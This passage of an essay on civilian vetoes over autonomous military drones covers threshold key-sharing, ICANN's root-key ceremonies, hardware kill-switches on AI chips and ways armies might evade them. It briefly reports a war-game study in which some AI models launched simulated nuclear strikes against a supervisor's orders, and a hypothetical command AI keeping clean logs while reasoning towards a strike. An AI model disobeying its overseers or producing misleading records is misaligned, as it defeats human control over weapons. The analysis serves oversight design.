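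The other risk is that an opposition majority could misuse its veto. The Constitutional Court noted that the Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials since Yoon took office, and that this raised concerns that it was using impeachment as a political tool. The court still found that none of this had created an emergency. A majority that impeaches freely might also withhold its signature from a lawful military operation to win a budget dispute. This seems a serious objection to requiring the Assembly's signature for all military action, but a weak one to requiring it only for operations in the Assembly's own building.

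Executive key holders can act fastest, but South Korea's Assembly can remove them from the arrangement by impeachment, which suspends an official until the Constitutional Court rules. The Assembly suspended Yoon on 14 December and the prime minister, then acting president, on 27 December, so the finance minister became the third person to hold the president's powers in two weeks. Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025) reports that the court reinstated the prime minister in March. If each successor's key had taken three days to start working, the country would twice have gone three days without a working presidential key.

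Judges take longest to decide whether the president broke the constitution. The Constitutional Court accepted the case on 14 December and ruled 111 days later, after the hearings described in U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Even with time to reflect, courts have disagreed about who was guilty. UA.News' *Seoul court acquits two former generals in martial law case* reports that in October 2026 a court acquitted six former officers accused of sending troops to the Assembly and other places, because it found no proof that they intended to undermine the constitution.

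But judges can decide narrower questions quickly, as they do when police ask for a warrant. Yoon's soldiers had no warrant when they entered the election commission, took phones from its staff and filmed its computer systems. A machine that required a judge's signature before searching an office or seizing a person would only enforce a rule that South Korea already had. The judge would not need to form a view on martial law, and could refuse simply because nobody had named a suspect or a crime. This requirement would not have kept the soldiers out of the Assembly's grounds, though, and a president planning a coup would have reason to go after the judges first. The list of people to trace that night included a retired chief justice and a retired Supreme Court justice.

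## Two shared keys in use, the internet's root key and a cryptographers' election

On the night of martial law in Seoul, a plotter could have arrested, dismissed or pressured any single key holder. The usual remedy is to divide the key among several people through a k-of-n threshold scheme. Such schemes date from 1979, and two civilian organisations have used them in practice. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, has divided control of the internet's root key this way since 2010. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional society of academic cryptographers, divided the key for its 2025 election and could not read the result.

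### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. This would take 462 ordinary locks and 252 keys per scientist, so Shamir uses a method based on geometry instead.

Suppose the secret is 12, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A straight line starts at height 12 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 5. The holders receive the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 17, 22 and 27. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 12. A holder with only one point can draw a line from it to any starting height, so he learns nothing about the secret from his piece. A parabola would require three holders, because it takes three points to determine one. Real systems use very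 large numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a prime, so that every possible secret stays equally likely to somebody with too few pieces.

A 3-of-5 scheme of this kind still works if a fire destroys two pieces, and it stays secure if a thief steals two others. The key is vulnerable when the holders combine their pieces. In Shamir's example, a company's executives carry magnetic cards, and a machine that has read any three cards makes a temporary copy of the signing key, signs a cheque and destroys the copy. Somebody who had tampered with the machine could keep the copy and sign cheques without the executives.

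With threshold signatures, the complete key never needs to exist in one place. Each holder's device uses its own piece of the key to compute part of a signature, and a computer combines enough of these parts into one ordinary signature. In 2024 the Internet Research Task Force, a research body linked to the internet's standards organisation, published a specification for one such method, called FROST.

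Instead of using a split key, drones could count separate signatures, as they do for order 412. With a threshold signature, each drone stores only one public key, so the state can replace a holder without updating the drones. But the signature looks the same whichever holders took part, so an inquiry could not tell from it who had approved an attack. Separate signatures identify every approver, though every drone must be updated when a holder changes. For a veto meant to make officials answerable, separate signatures seem worth the trouble.

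### The root key ceremonies

Browsers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Anyone who could falsify the answers could send people to a fake bank website. Digital signatures let computers check the answers, and the chain of signatures ends at one key pair, the root key. Machines all over the world store its public half, much as the drones in group 7 would store the public keys of the minister and the judge.

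The secret half of the root key is stored in secure hardware in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA, the arm of ICANN that runs the root, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). The officers must come from separate organisations outside ICANN, its affiliate PTI and Verisign, the company that maintains the root's data. Each site has its own seven officers, and seven other people keep pieces of the key that protects the backups (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, 2022). No contract obliges any of these 21 volunteers to turn up.

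The root key and the smartcards that activate it stay in two safes, not with the officers. One safe holds the hardware that stores the key, and the other holds the smartcards, sealed in tamper-evident bags inside deposit boxes. APNIC Blog's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) explains that each box needs two physical keys, one that an officer takes home and one that ICANN's side keeps. Different people know the combinations of the two safes, staff may not enter the safe room alone, and the officers may not enter the building without an escort. As with the Thor missiles in Britain, neither side is supposed to be able to proceed without the other.

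ICANN's staff have a slight advantage over the crypto officers, because the hardware, safes and boxes are on ICANN's premises. A large enough group of dishonest staff could presumably force the boxes open, but the officers would probably notice. In *Signing the root in public* (APNIC Blog, 2025), a crypto officer describes checking the bags, seals and serial numbers at each ceremony. ICANN also streams the ceremonies, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* publishes the scripts, audit logs, photographs and outside auditors' certificates. An army would be reluctant to publish as much about its keys.

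The officers have an easier decision than a minister would. At a typical ceremony, the hardware signs the working keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. To make sure nobody has swapped the file, a Verisign representative whom the participants know can read out its fingerprint over a loudspeaker phone, or software can check the file against the previous request. The officers confirm that the file is genuine and that everyone has followed the script, but they don't have to decide whether the request is wise. In Torges's terms, the ceremonies protect integrity. They are good evidence that rival organisations can share custody of a key for years, but little evidence of how well the same people would judge an attack order.

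The schedule also allows a ceremony to be delayed without harm. A ceremony produces nine signatures for the coming quarter, one for every ten days. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so they overlap, and the ceremony has to take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by four days, and internet users noticed nothing.

The pandemic was a harder test, because it kept all the officers away at once. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the April 2020 ceremony and the next one, ten months later, each signed for three calendar quarters instead of one. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, add that officers attended remotely until normal ceremonies resumed in 2022. Remote officers could not turn their own keys, so somebody at the site must have done it.

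Signing in advance was a sensible way to keep the internet running, but in a military veto it would have meant that the officers' refusal had no effect for nine months. Control would have passed to whoever stored the signed files. IANA's procedure therefore requires staff to lock up any extra signatures made during a disaster and release them only when they are due. A defence ministry expecting a crisis would have a good excuse to ask for a stock of signed mandates, and a civilian key holder should be wary of providing one.

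### The lost election

The IACR (2025) used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts each ballot, in an election for three directors and four officers. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees. Each held part of the key needed to decrypt the tally, and all three parts were required. According to the association's statement, which DIGIT quotes, this was meant to ensure that no two trustees could collude to learn the outcome or read individual votes.

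When voting closed in November 2025, two trustees supplied their parts of the key, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his. The encrypted votes were intact on the server, but nobody could read them. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association decided to hold the election again under a two-of-three rule. According to a BBC report reposted by SoylentNews, it also promised the trustees a clear written procedure.

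The new two-of-three rule lets any two trustees collude, which the old three-of-three rule was meant to prevent, and heise online's *WTF* describes it as slightly weaker. The change was still a good one. If each trustee has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest and a 10 percent chance of losing a key, three-of-three fails to produce a result 27 percent of the time, and two-of-three fails 2.8 percent of the time. The chance that enough trustees collude rises from about 0.01 percent to 0.7 percent.

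NDTV reports that Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Abdalla was then the association's president, and the presidency was one of the posts up for election. There is no sign that this affected anything, but a state that had to replace a key holder quickly would be tempted to pick somebody already close to power.

A lost signing key does less damage than a lost decryption key. The IACR's votes could not be recovered, but a defence minister who loses a signing device can get a new one, and the drones stay locked only until they accept the new device's public key. The loss becomes permanent if the state requires a signature from the lost key to replace it.

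### Five holders

Choosing k in a k-of-n scheme is a version of the always/never dilemma. Suppose a veto over a drone force has five holders. Each has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, because somebody has stolen the key or won the holder over, and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when an order needs signing. For now, assume that these risks are independent from one holder to the next.

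Under 3-of-5, a wrongful approval needs at least three compromised holders. The chance that a particular three are compromised and the other two are not is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.011 percent. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, so the chance of exactly three compromised holders is about 0.113 percent. Adding the small chances of four or five brings the total to 0.12 percent. A lawful order gets stuck if three or more holders are unavailable. The same method gives the other rows.

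| Signatures required | Chance of wrongful approval | Chance that a lawful order is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The middle row looks excellent, since both failures happen less than 1 percent of the time. ICANN's 3-of-7 scheme leans further towards "always". On the same assumptions, it would have about a 0.4 percent chance of wrongful approval and about a 0.02 percent chance of blockage.

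But the figures hold only if the holders are compromised independently, and a coup is an organised attempt to compromise several people at once. The same soldiers can visit all five holders on one night. The holders may also belong to one party, live in one city, depend on one phone network and use signing devices from one supplier.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an event that compromises all five key holders at once. The chance of a wrongful approval then rises from 0.12 percent to 1.1 percent under 3-of-5, and from almost nothing to 1 percent under 5-of-5. Requiring two more signatures now hardly reduces that chance, but it still raises the chance of a blocked order from under 1 percent to 41 percent. It would be better to choose holders from rival parties and separate institutions, in different cities, with their own guards.

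Key holders can also all become unavailable at once. The pandemic kept every crypto officer at home in the same month, and a war could be more disruptive, so a state would need key holders in several regions.

All the holders may also rely on the same cryptographic method. In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a way to break RSA, a widely used method that protects the root key. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the paper behind the rumour did not concern RSA and described only theoretical attacks on two newer methods. If the rumour had been true, an attacker could have forged every holder's signature, and the choice between three and five would have made no difference. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would move the root key from RSA to another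 method, but the whole internet would still depend on one method at a time. A drone that checks separate signatures can let holders use different methods. If two of five holders use one method, two use another and the fifth uses a third, breaking any one method gives an attacker at most two of the three signatures needed.

### A threshold is not a veto

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a judge who thinks an attack unlawful can refuse to sign, but the attack still goes ahead if three of the other four holders approve. Blocking it takes three refusals. Blocking a k-of-n scheme takes n − k + 1 refusals, so five of the seven officers at an ICANN site would have to refuse. Shamir saw this as a strength of threshold schemes. He warned that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group, and pointed out that a suitable k and n let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block. The IACR's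 original rule gave each trustee a veto, which Yung in effect used by accident.

A state that wants a particular person to be able to block an attack alone has to make that person's signature compulsory. Suppose every order needs the commander's signature and the signatures of any two of three civilians, with the same 5 and 10 percent chances as before. The chance that at least two of the three civilians are compromised is about 0.7 percent. A wrongful approval also requires a compromised commander, which has a 5 percent chance, so its overall probability is 0.04 percent, a third of the figure for 3-of-5.

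A lawful order goes through if the commander and at least two of the civilians are available. The probabilities are 90 percent for the commander and 97.2 percent for the civilians. Multiplying them gives 87.5 percent, so the order fails to go through 12.5 percent of the time, mostly because the commander is unavailable. An equally reachable deputy with a separate key would cut that failure rate to 3.8 percent but would double the chance of wrongful approval to about 0.07 percent.

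The 0.04 percent figure does not apply if the commander is the plotter, because his signature is certain. He then needs only two of the three civilian signatures, which brings the plot's chance of success back to 0.7 percent. If he instead held one of five equal keys in a 3-of-5 scheme, he would need two of the other four, and his chance would be 1.4 percent, about twice as high.

In this example, only the commander can veto an order alone. Two of the three civilians must refuse to block one, so a judge who dissents alone cannot stop it. Requiring the judge's signature would fix that, but lawful orders would then be blocked at least 10 percent of the time because the judge could not be reached. No choice of k or n avoids this, because anyone who can block an order by refusing to sign also blocks it when they cannot be reached.

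Shamir's scheme can express such rules by giving some holders more pieces than others. If the commander gets two pieces, each civilian gets one, and four are needed, then the commander and two civilians can sign, but the three civilians together cannot. With separate signatures, the checking module only has to check for the commander's signature and count the civilians'.

### Replacing key holders

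IANA lists 18 replacements among the 21 volunteers between 2010 and July 2025, never more than two at a time. An election can replace every minister on one day, so a state would have to replace its key holders much faster.

Shamir showed how to issue fresh pieces without changing the key, by drawing a new curve that starts at the same secret. Old pieces do not combine with new ones, so a thief who steals one piece from each set never collects enough. But if a cabinet loses office, three former ministers who kept copies of their pieces from the same set can still rebuild the key and sign orders. The state would therefore need a new key after a change of government, and every drone would need its public half.

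The root key shows how slow replacing a shared key can be when nobody controls all the machines that use it. ICANN planned its first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because signals from some of the computers that look up addresses suggested they did not yet have the new key. For the second replacement, ICANN generated a key in 2023 but had to retire it because the hardware was reaching the end of its supported life. It generated another in April 2024, published the public half in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. In the meantime, it kept both keys valid so that computers could learn the new one (ICANN, 2026). JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says that the change went to plan, that ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems, and that it would revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

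An army could change keys faster than the internet can, since it owns its drones and knows where most of them are. But a drone that spent the changeover in a sealed container would still reject valid orders from the new government, or accept orders from the old one. A few months in which both keys work is convenient for the internet, but in a drone force it would let a defeated government still approve attacks. The state could instead load the winners' public keys as soon as the result is official, set to start working on inauguration day, and have the losers' keys expire the same day. Whoever certifies the winner would then decide who controls the weapons, which would give a plotter another reason to send soldiers to the election commission.

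The rule for replacing holders also needs as much protection as the rule for approving orders. Suppose an attack needs all five signatures, but any three holders can appoint a replacement. Three holders who want the attack can then replace the two who object, so the real threshold is three. But if a replacement also needs all five signatures, one lost key can block all further attack orders permanently. A reasonable compromise is to let fewer than five holders appoint a replacement, but delay the change by, say, two weeks and notify parliament at once, so that the objectors have time to go to court.

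### Theft, force and inspection

It must be possible to revoke, or cancel, a key whose holder is hostile. The old root key signs the notice of its own retirement, which suits an orderly replacement but not a dismissed minister who has kept the device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate plans for absent officers, a compromised key and a lost one. For drones, the remaining holders would have to be able to revoke a key without its owner. They could do this quickly, before any replacement takes effect, because revoking a compromised key cannot by itself release a weapon as long as the number of signatures required stays the same. Revoking keys can still block lawful orders, so the law would have to limit how many the holders could revoke without a court's approval.

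Under a 3-of-5 permission design, a plotter has to make three people sign, and killing or jailing them doesn't help unless he can appoint their successors. Under a stop design that needs three of five signatures, he only has to keep three of the holders from signing, which he could do by locking them up.

ICANN's custody arrangement helps protect against kidnapping. A criminal who threatened a crypto officer at home would get only the key to a deposit box inside a guarded building, where staff and witnesses would see anyone using it. A state could likewise keep the signing devices in a courthouse or in parliament, guarded by people who do not answer to the defence ministry. This would suit an operation planned days ahead, but holders who had to sign new mandates every six hours would need to live there. Devices could also accept a second PIN that seems to work but produces an invalid signature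 and raises an alarm. This would do little more than delay a kidnapper, who would discover the trick when the drones stayed locked.

Inspection is the easiest part of the upkeep. IANA makes the people who hold pieces of the backup key prove once a year that they still have them. A similar test of the IACR's trustees on the day voting opened would have exposed any key already lost. Holders of a military veto could sign a harmless test message every month, and an auditor who works for parliament could report how many did so. The auditor should also occasionally send a drill order that the holders ought to refuse, such as an attack outside the permitted area, to find out whether they read what they sign.

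## Chips that stop without a fresh signature

Dividing a key among several people protects it from thieves and plotters, but the machine still has to check the signatures. A defence ministry could remove that check, because it owns the machines, employs the technicians and chooses the software. Researchers who study the governance of AI chips face nearly the same problem, because they want governments to make binding promises about data centres that those governments control. They propose building the check into hardware that the owner cannot easily open and that stops working unless outsiders keep approving it.

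### A second processor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this device called a flexHEG. Engineers would seal an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data, sign statements about what the chip has done and block work that breaks a set of rules. The rules might forbid training a model above a certain size without a safety test.

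If someone tries to open the case, a separate circuit erases the device's secret keys, so it can no longer sign anything that outsiders will believe. The circuit can also permanently ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. No remote command can trigger this. An army would insist on that, since an enemy who could send such a command could destroy the army's computers from a distance.

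The guarantee processor can also require regular software updates, for example every three months, and block the AI chip if one doesn't arrive. An owner who stops cooperating then loses the use of the chip within months.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, puts the lock inside the AI chip itself, in thousands of copies. Each copy, or "security block", controls some small but essential job, such as routing data, and works like this:

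1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero and does no work.
2. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, increases the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops until a new licence arrives.

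An old licence will not work with a new random number, so the number does the same job as the serial number on order 412. The owner also cannot load a different public key, because the key is part of the circuit. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Attackers would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control, whereas they usually need only one weak point.

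Petrie's chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place. This can also lock out honest owners, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A headquarters whose generator failed would need new licences before its planning software could restart. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, but a long licence does not help a chip that has just restarted. An enemy could exploit this by attacking the power supply and the licensing office together.

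### Approvers, expiry and a fallback

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how several states could jointly decide which rules the guarantee processor enforces. The manufacturer stores the public keys of a few "approvers", probably major states or blocs, in each device. The device accepts a change to the rules only if every approver has signed it, so any approver can veto a change. With majority voting instead, a majority could write rules that throttle one state's chips or models. But requiring unanimity means that the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become.

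The paper mentions the domestic case only in a footnote, which says that if a country's military is largely AI-based, "whoever controls those AI systems will have ...", so hardware guarantees could help preserve democratic, civilian control. If the approvers were a president, a legislature and a court, the initial rules would have to require signed mandates, because a veto over rule changes cannot stop an operation that the rules already allow.

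An approver has more power if updates expire. Each update then works for a limited time, after which the device locks down, so an approver can stop every device by refusing to sign the next update. The US Constitution similarly bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. A legislature with a signing key could set a much shorter period, and if it refused to sign, the machines would stop without anybody having to enforce its decision.

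Aarne and Petrie mostly treat the power to withhold a signature as a danger. An approver who had secretly found a way around the check on its own chips could refuse to renew the rules and disable everyone else's chips. They suggest letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. But an approver might then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. To prevent this, they propose requiring more signatures for an extension, having chips report which version they run, or keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs.

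The legislature has a veto over the army only if the rules can't be extended without its approval. If any two of the three approvers can extend them, a president with a compliant court can keep the machines running against the legislature's wishes. Requiring the legislature's approval, however, also lets it disarm the country by doing nothing.

The second arrangement would be less dangerous with a baseline ruleset, a permanent and more restrictive set of rules that the device falls back on when its current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because it would always allow small-scale computing. An army's baseline could let its machines return to base and intercept incoming missiles, but not enter a city. A legislature could then withhold its signature without leaving the country defenceless, which would make its threat to do so more believable.

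According to the paper, a baseline ruleset would probably be very hard to build into early versions, and a chip would struggle to tell whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. The chip could not apply a rule that permitted "defence" in general, so an army's fallback would have to list particular programs, such as an air-defence system that all the approvers had inspected.

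### One signature for every machine

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a blunter design in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI became dangerous. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, had all provided signatures that week.

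The signatures would not name a device, so anyone could copy a signed message such as "week 12 of 2027" to any machine. The three bodies therefore could not keep one data centre running while they shut down another. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* quotes his term for this, "all-or-nothing". With Petrie's licences, the authoriser can refuse one owner, because each licence fits a single random number from a single block.

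Buterin made this choice because he thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt their own forces from any safety law they pass. A signature that works on every machine would prevent such an exemption. A government could still order machines built without the trusted chip, and Buterin would rely on random checks to find them.

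The same feature makes his scheme almost useless against a single unlawful operation, because a signatory who wanted to stop one attack would have to shut down most of the world's AI computing, including the victim's. A national version could use one signature for all of an army's AI computers and leave civilian ones alone. The president could not then keep a loyal guard's machines running while the rest of the army's stopped, as he could if he controlled licences for individual devices. But to stop the army's computers, the legislature would also have to stop its air defences, unless those defences had a baseline to fall back on.

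A weekly signature is also too slow to stop a coup on its first night. South Korea's National Assembly voted to lift martial law 2 hours and 35 minutes after President Yoon declared it. A weekly approval expiring at a random time would have had about a 1.5 percent chance of lapsing in that period, and a plotter who knew the schedule would start just after a renewal. He would still need all three signatures to keep the machines running for a second week.

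Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap. He assumes that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

### What engineers and Congress have produced

Petrie's security blocks and the full flexHEG were only designs when they were published in 2025, though some of the parts already existed. Engineers had built signature-checking circuits small enough for Petrie's blocks. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra had designed security chips that anyone could examine. Nvidia sold AI chips with "confidential computing", which encrypts data while the chip works on it and lets users verify some facts about the chip.

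Petrie warns that new hardware takes years to design and that older chips stay in use for years after that. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial modules would withstand a hostile state, because chipmakers rush products to market and few buyers can judge how secure a chip is. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, is more optimistic about checking how data centres use AI. It concludes this could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort, including installing special verification hardware.

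Location checks are closer to adoption. In one method, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, could bring such checks into wide use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release that says the bill requires the Commerce Department to introduce location verification, but ZDNet Korea reports that it mandates neither location tracking nor a remote shutdown.

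The committee's text supports the second account. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), allows software, hardware or merely periodic audits of the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these and have up to a year to impose a requirement on exported chips.

Accounts conflict on whether the strictest option is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing,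 and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval the chip bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. The chip bill is meant to show where exported chips are, regardless of who is using them or for what task, and would not give anyone a veto over the American armed forces.

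### When the army owns the hardware

Petrie designed his blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars. He treats a state as a harder case if it physically possesses the chips and perhaps has some influence over their manufacture. This harder case includes a defence ministry that wants to escape a civilian veto.

Commercial products have failed even against less powerful attackers. In the autumn of 2025, academic teams in Europe and the United States published attacks that defeated the protected areas of Intel's and AMD's server processors. Cloud companies use these areas to keep customers' data secret from whoever runs the machine. Intel and AMD replied that the attacks required physical access, which the features were not designed to withstand. That is a reasonable answer for a cloud company that can guard its machines, but it offers little reassurance about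 a veto over an army, whose technicians have physical access to the chips every day.

The flexHEG case is meant to resist people with physical access, but Aarne and Petrie don't think anyone could trust it entirely without supervision, and they expect it to need inspections. Such a lock can make removal slow, expensive and visible, but it is only useful if it holds for longer than the time between inspections.

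An army can also get around the lock without attacking it. Even if the hardware accepts only updates signed by the civilian key holders, the army can buy parts that never had a lock.

For treaties, Aarne and Petrie lean towards devices that report what they are doing but do not enforce rules. If one state cheats, the others will notice and can drop their own restrictions at once. With enforced rules, a state that had secretly broken its locks could gain a long lead while its rivals worked out how to remove theirs. This reasoning does not apply to a civilian veto, because a parliament that catches the army cheating has no army of its own to respond with. The parliament needs a lock that holds at least until courts, journalists and unwilling officers can react.

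The danger of a secret flaw does apply here. If the defence ministry found one and could veto updates, it could block the repair. The ministry should therefore have no power to block security fixes, even if other changes require its signature.

### Locking the command layer

Expensive tamper protection suits small drones poorly because many use cheap commercial circuit boards, and a sealed case with sensors could cost more than the board inside it. Aarne and Petrie also ask how anyone could integrate a secure module so firmly that an army at war could not swap in an unrestricted chip, but they leave the question open. If replacing a board took a technician half an hour, a hundred technicians working ten hours a day could convert 10,000 drones in five days.

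The command layer is a better place for these chips. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), defence contractors already sell software that automatically assigns tasks to drones, and will probably add the most advanced AI models to it. These models run on data-centre chips, which come from a few manufacturers and sit in buildings with reliable power and network connections.

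A guarantee processor would let the command software send a task to the drones only if a valid mandate covered it. The processor would then sign the task, and the drones would accept only tasks with that signature. A plotter could still remove the check from the drones, but he would have no software to direct all 10,000 of them. He would need thousands of pilots, any of whom might refuse.

The plotter could get around this by running command software on unlocked chips. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international system could exempt consumer graphics chips, and that small amounts of unregistered computing power would always be available. Their design can encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved devices, which would force the plotter to find another model, but a publicly available one might be good enough to take over a capital. If Buterin is right about how fast computing power spreads,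 the protection would weaken every year as smaller machines became able to direct a swarm. It also wouldn't cover command software that runs on a lead drone instead of in a data centre.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The army could instead train the command model to assign tasks only when it has a mandate, but outsiders could not confirm that the training had worked. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but experts do not agree on any method of reading an AI model's intentions from its internal workings.

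Fujimoto and Benz cite a war-game experiment on twelve models from 2025 or earlier, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The results do not predict how a fielded system would behave, because the strikes were simulated and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. They do show that a model can disregard an instruction that everyone thought was clear.

Inspectors also cannot rely on records that the model produces. Help Net Security describes a hypothetical command system that keeps perfect authentication logs and exchanges the right confirmations with an ally while its internal reasoning moves towards a pre-emptive strike. A separate module avoids this problem, because inspectors can test it directly with an unsigned order.

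The module works only if it controls every route from the model to the weapons. If the model can also reach the drones through a maintenance network, it can send them tasks that bypass the module. Inspectors therefore have to examine the wiring of the whole headquarters as well as the module.

### Checking that the fielded system is the inspected one

Inspectors might approve a sound module in a laboratory without learning that the army had installed a different one. Aarne and Petrie propose checks that start in the factory. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and representatives of each bloc would watch production. Inspectors would also test about one in 1,000 finished devices much more thoroughly and compare images of its circuits with the approved design. If a saboteur altered 1,000 devices, there would be a 63 percent chance that the sample included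 at least one of them.

A parliament could copy this by letting the opposition choose one of the testing laboratories. The paper also suggests having two processors from rival suppliers handle the same data and locking the device if their results differ. For an army, the ministry could choose one supplier and the legislature the other.

After delivery, inspectors can check a device's software from a distance through remote attestation. They send the device a fresh random number. The device returns that number with a fingerprint of the software it is running, and signs both with a secret key that never leaves the device. The random number shows that the reply is new, and the fingerprint shows whether the software is the approved version.

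Remote attestation lets inspectors check the chip but not what the chip is connected to. A drone could carry an approved module that passes every check while a different board controls the weapon. Inspectors therefore also have to test randomly chosen drones at the firing range, as the Minuteman story suggests. Parliament's inspectors have an easier job than foreign ones would, because they can hold security clearances and look inside the drones.

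Random tests are good at detecting mass removal. If a plotter has unlocked half of 10,000 drones, ten random tests will almost certainly find at least one. But he may need far fewer drones, since Yoon sent only about 1,500 soldiers. If he has unlocked 300, ten tests have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and it takes about 100 tests to reach 95 percent.

The tests also have to be unannounced. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, because a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment away beforehand. An army could likewise move 300 drones away before a scheduled test.

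A state could also hide drones and report them destroyed. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret data centre. The claim would be more believable for drones, because armies lose them constantly in wartime. Aarne and Petrie propose issuing no more licences for missing devices. Hidden drones with intact locks would then stop working when their last licences ran out.

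## Armed drones cut off from their operators in Ukraine

A chip that stops working without a fresh signature is useful only if the signature can reach it. Near the front line in Ukraine it often can't, because both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Jamming is a major reason both sides are developing drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. It also prevents a minister who changes their mind after launch from calling off the attack.

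### How the pilot dropped out

Until recently, attack drones in Ukraine generally either had a human pilot or flew to coordinates entered beforehand. A pilot needs a link that carries video back and steering commands out. Some drones use radio, while others trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable cannot be jammed, so a civilian could in principle stop such a drone until the last second, but the drone can fly no further than its cable. Piloting is also dangerous. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes the pilots as prime targets.

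The first step away from piloting was "last mile" software, which lets the pilot pick a target on the video and then locks on and steers the drone through the final stretch. A fully autonomous drone also picks the target. Each step moves the last chance to call off the attack earlier. A pilot with a working link can turn the drone away until impact, a pilot using last-mile software may lose the link after lock-on, and once a fully autonomous drone without a link has launched, nobody can recall it.

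Such drones still seem to be rare. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), drawing partly on interviews with members of the Ukrainian armed forces, concluded that drone autonomy still requires significant pilot involvement. The main public evidence that people have died without a human choosing the final target comes from two cases in Ukraine, and in both it comes mostly from one side.

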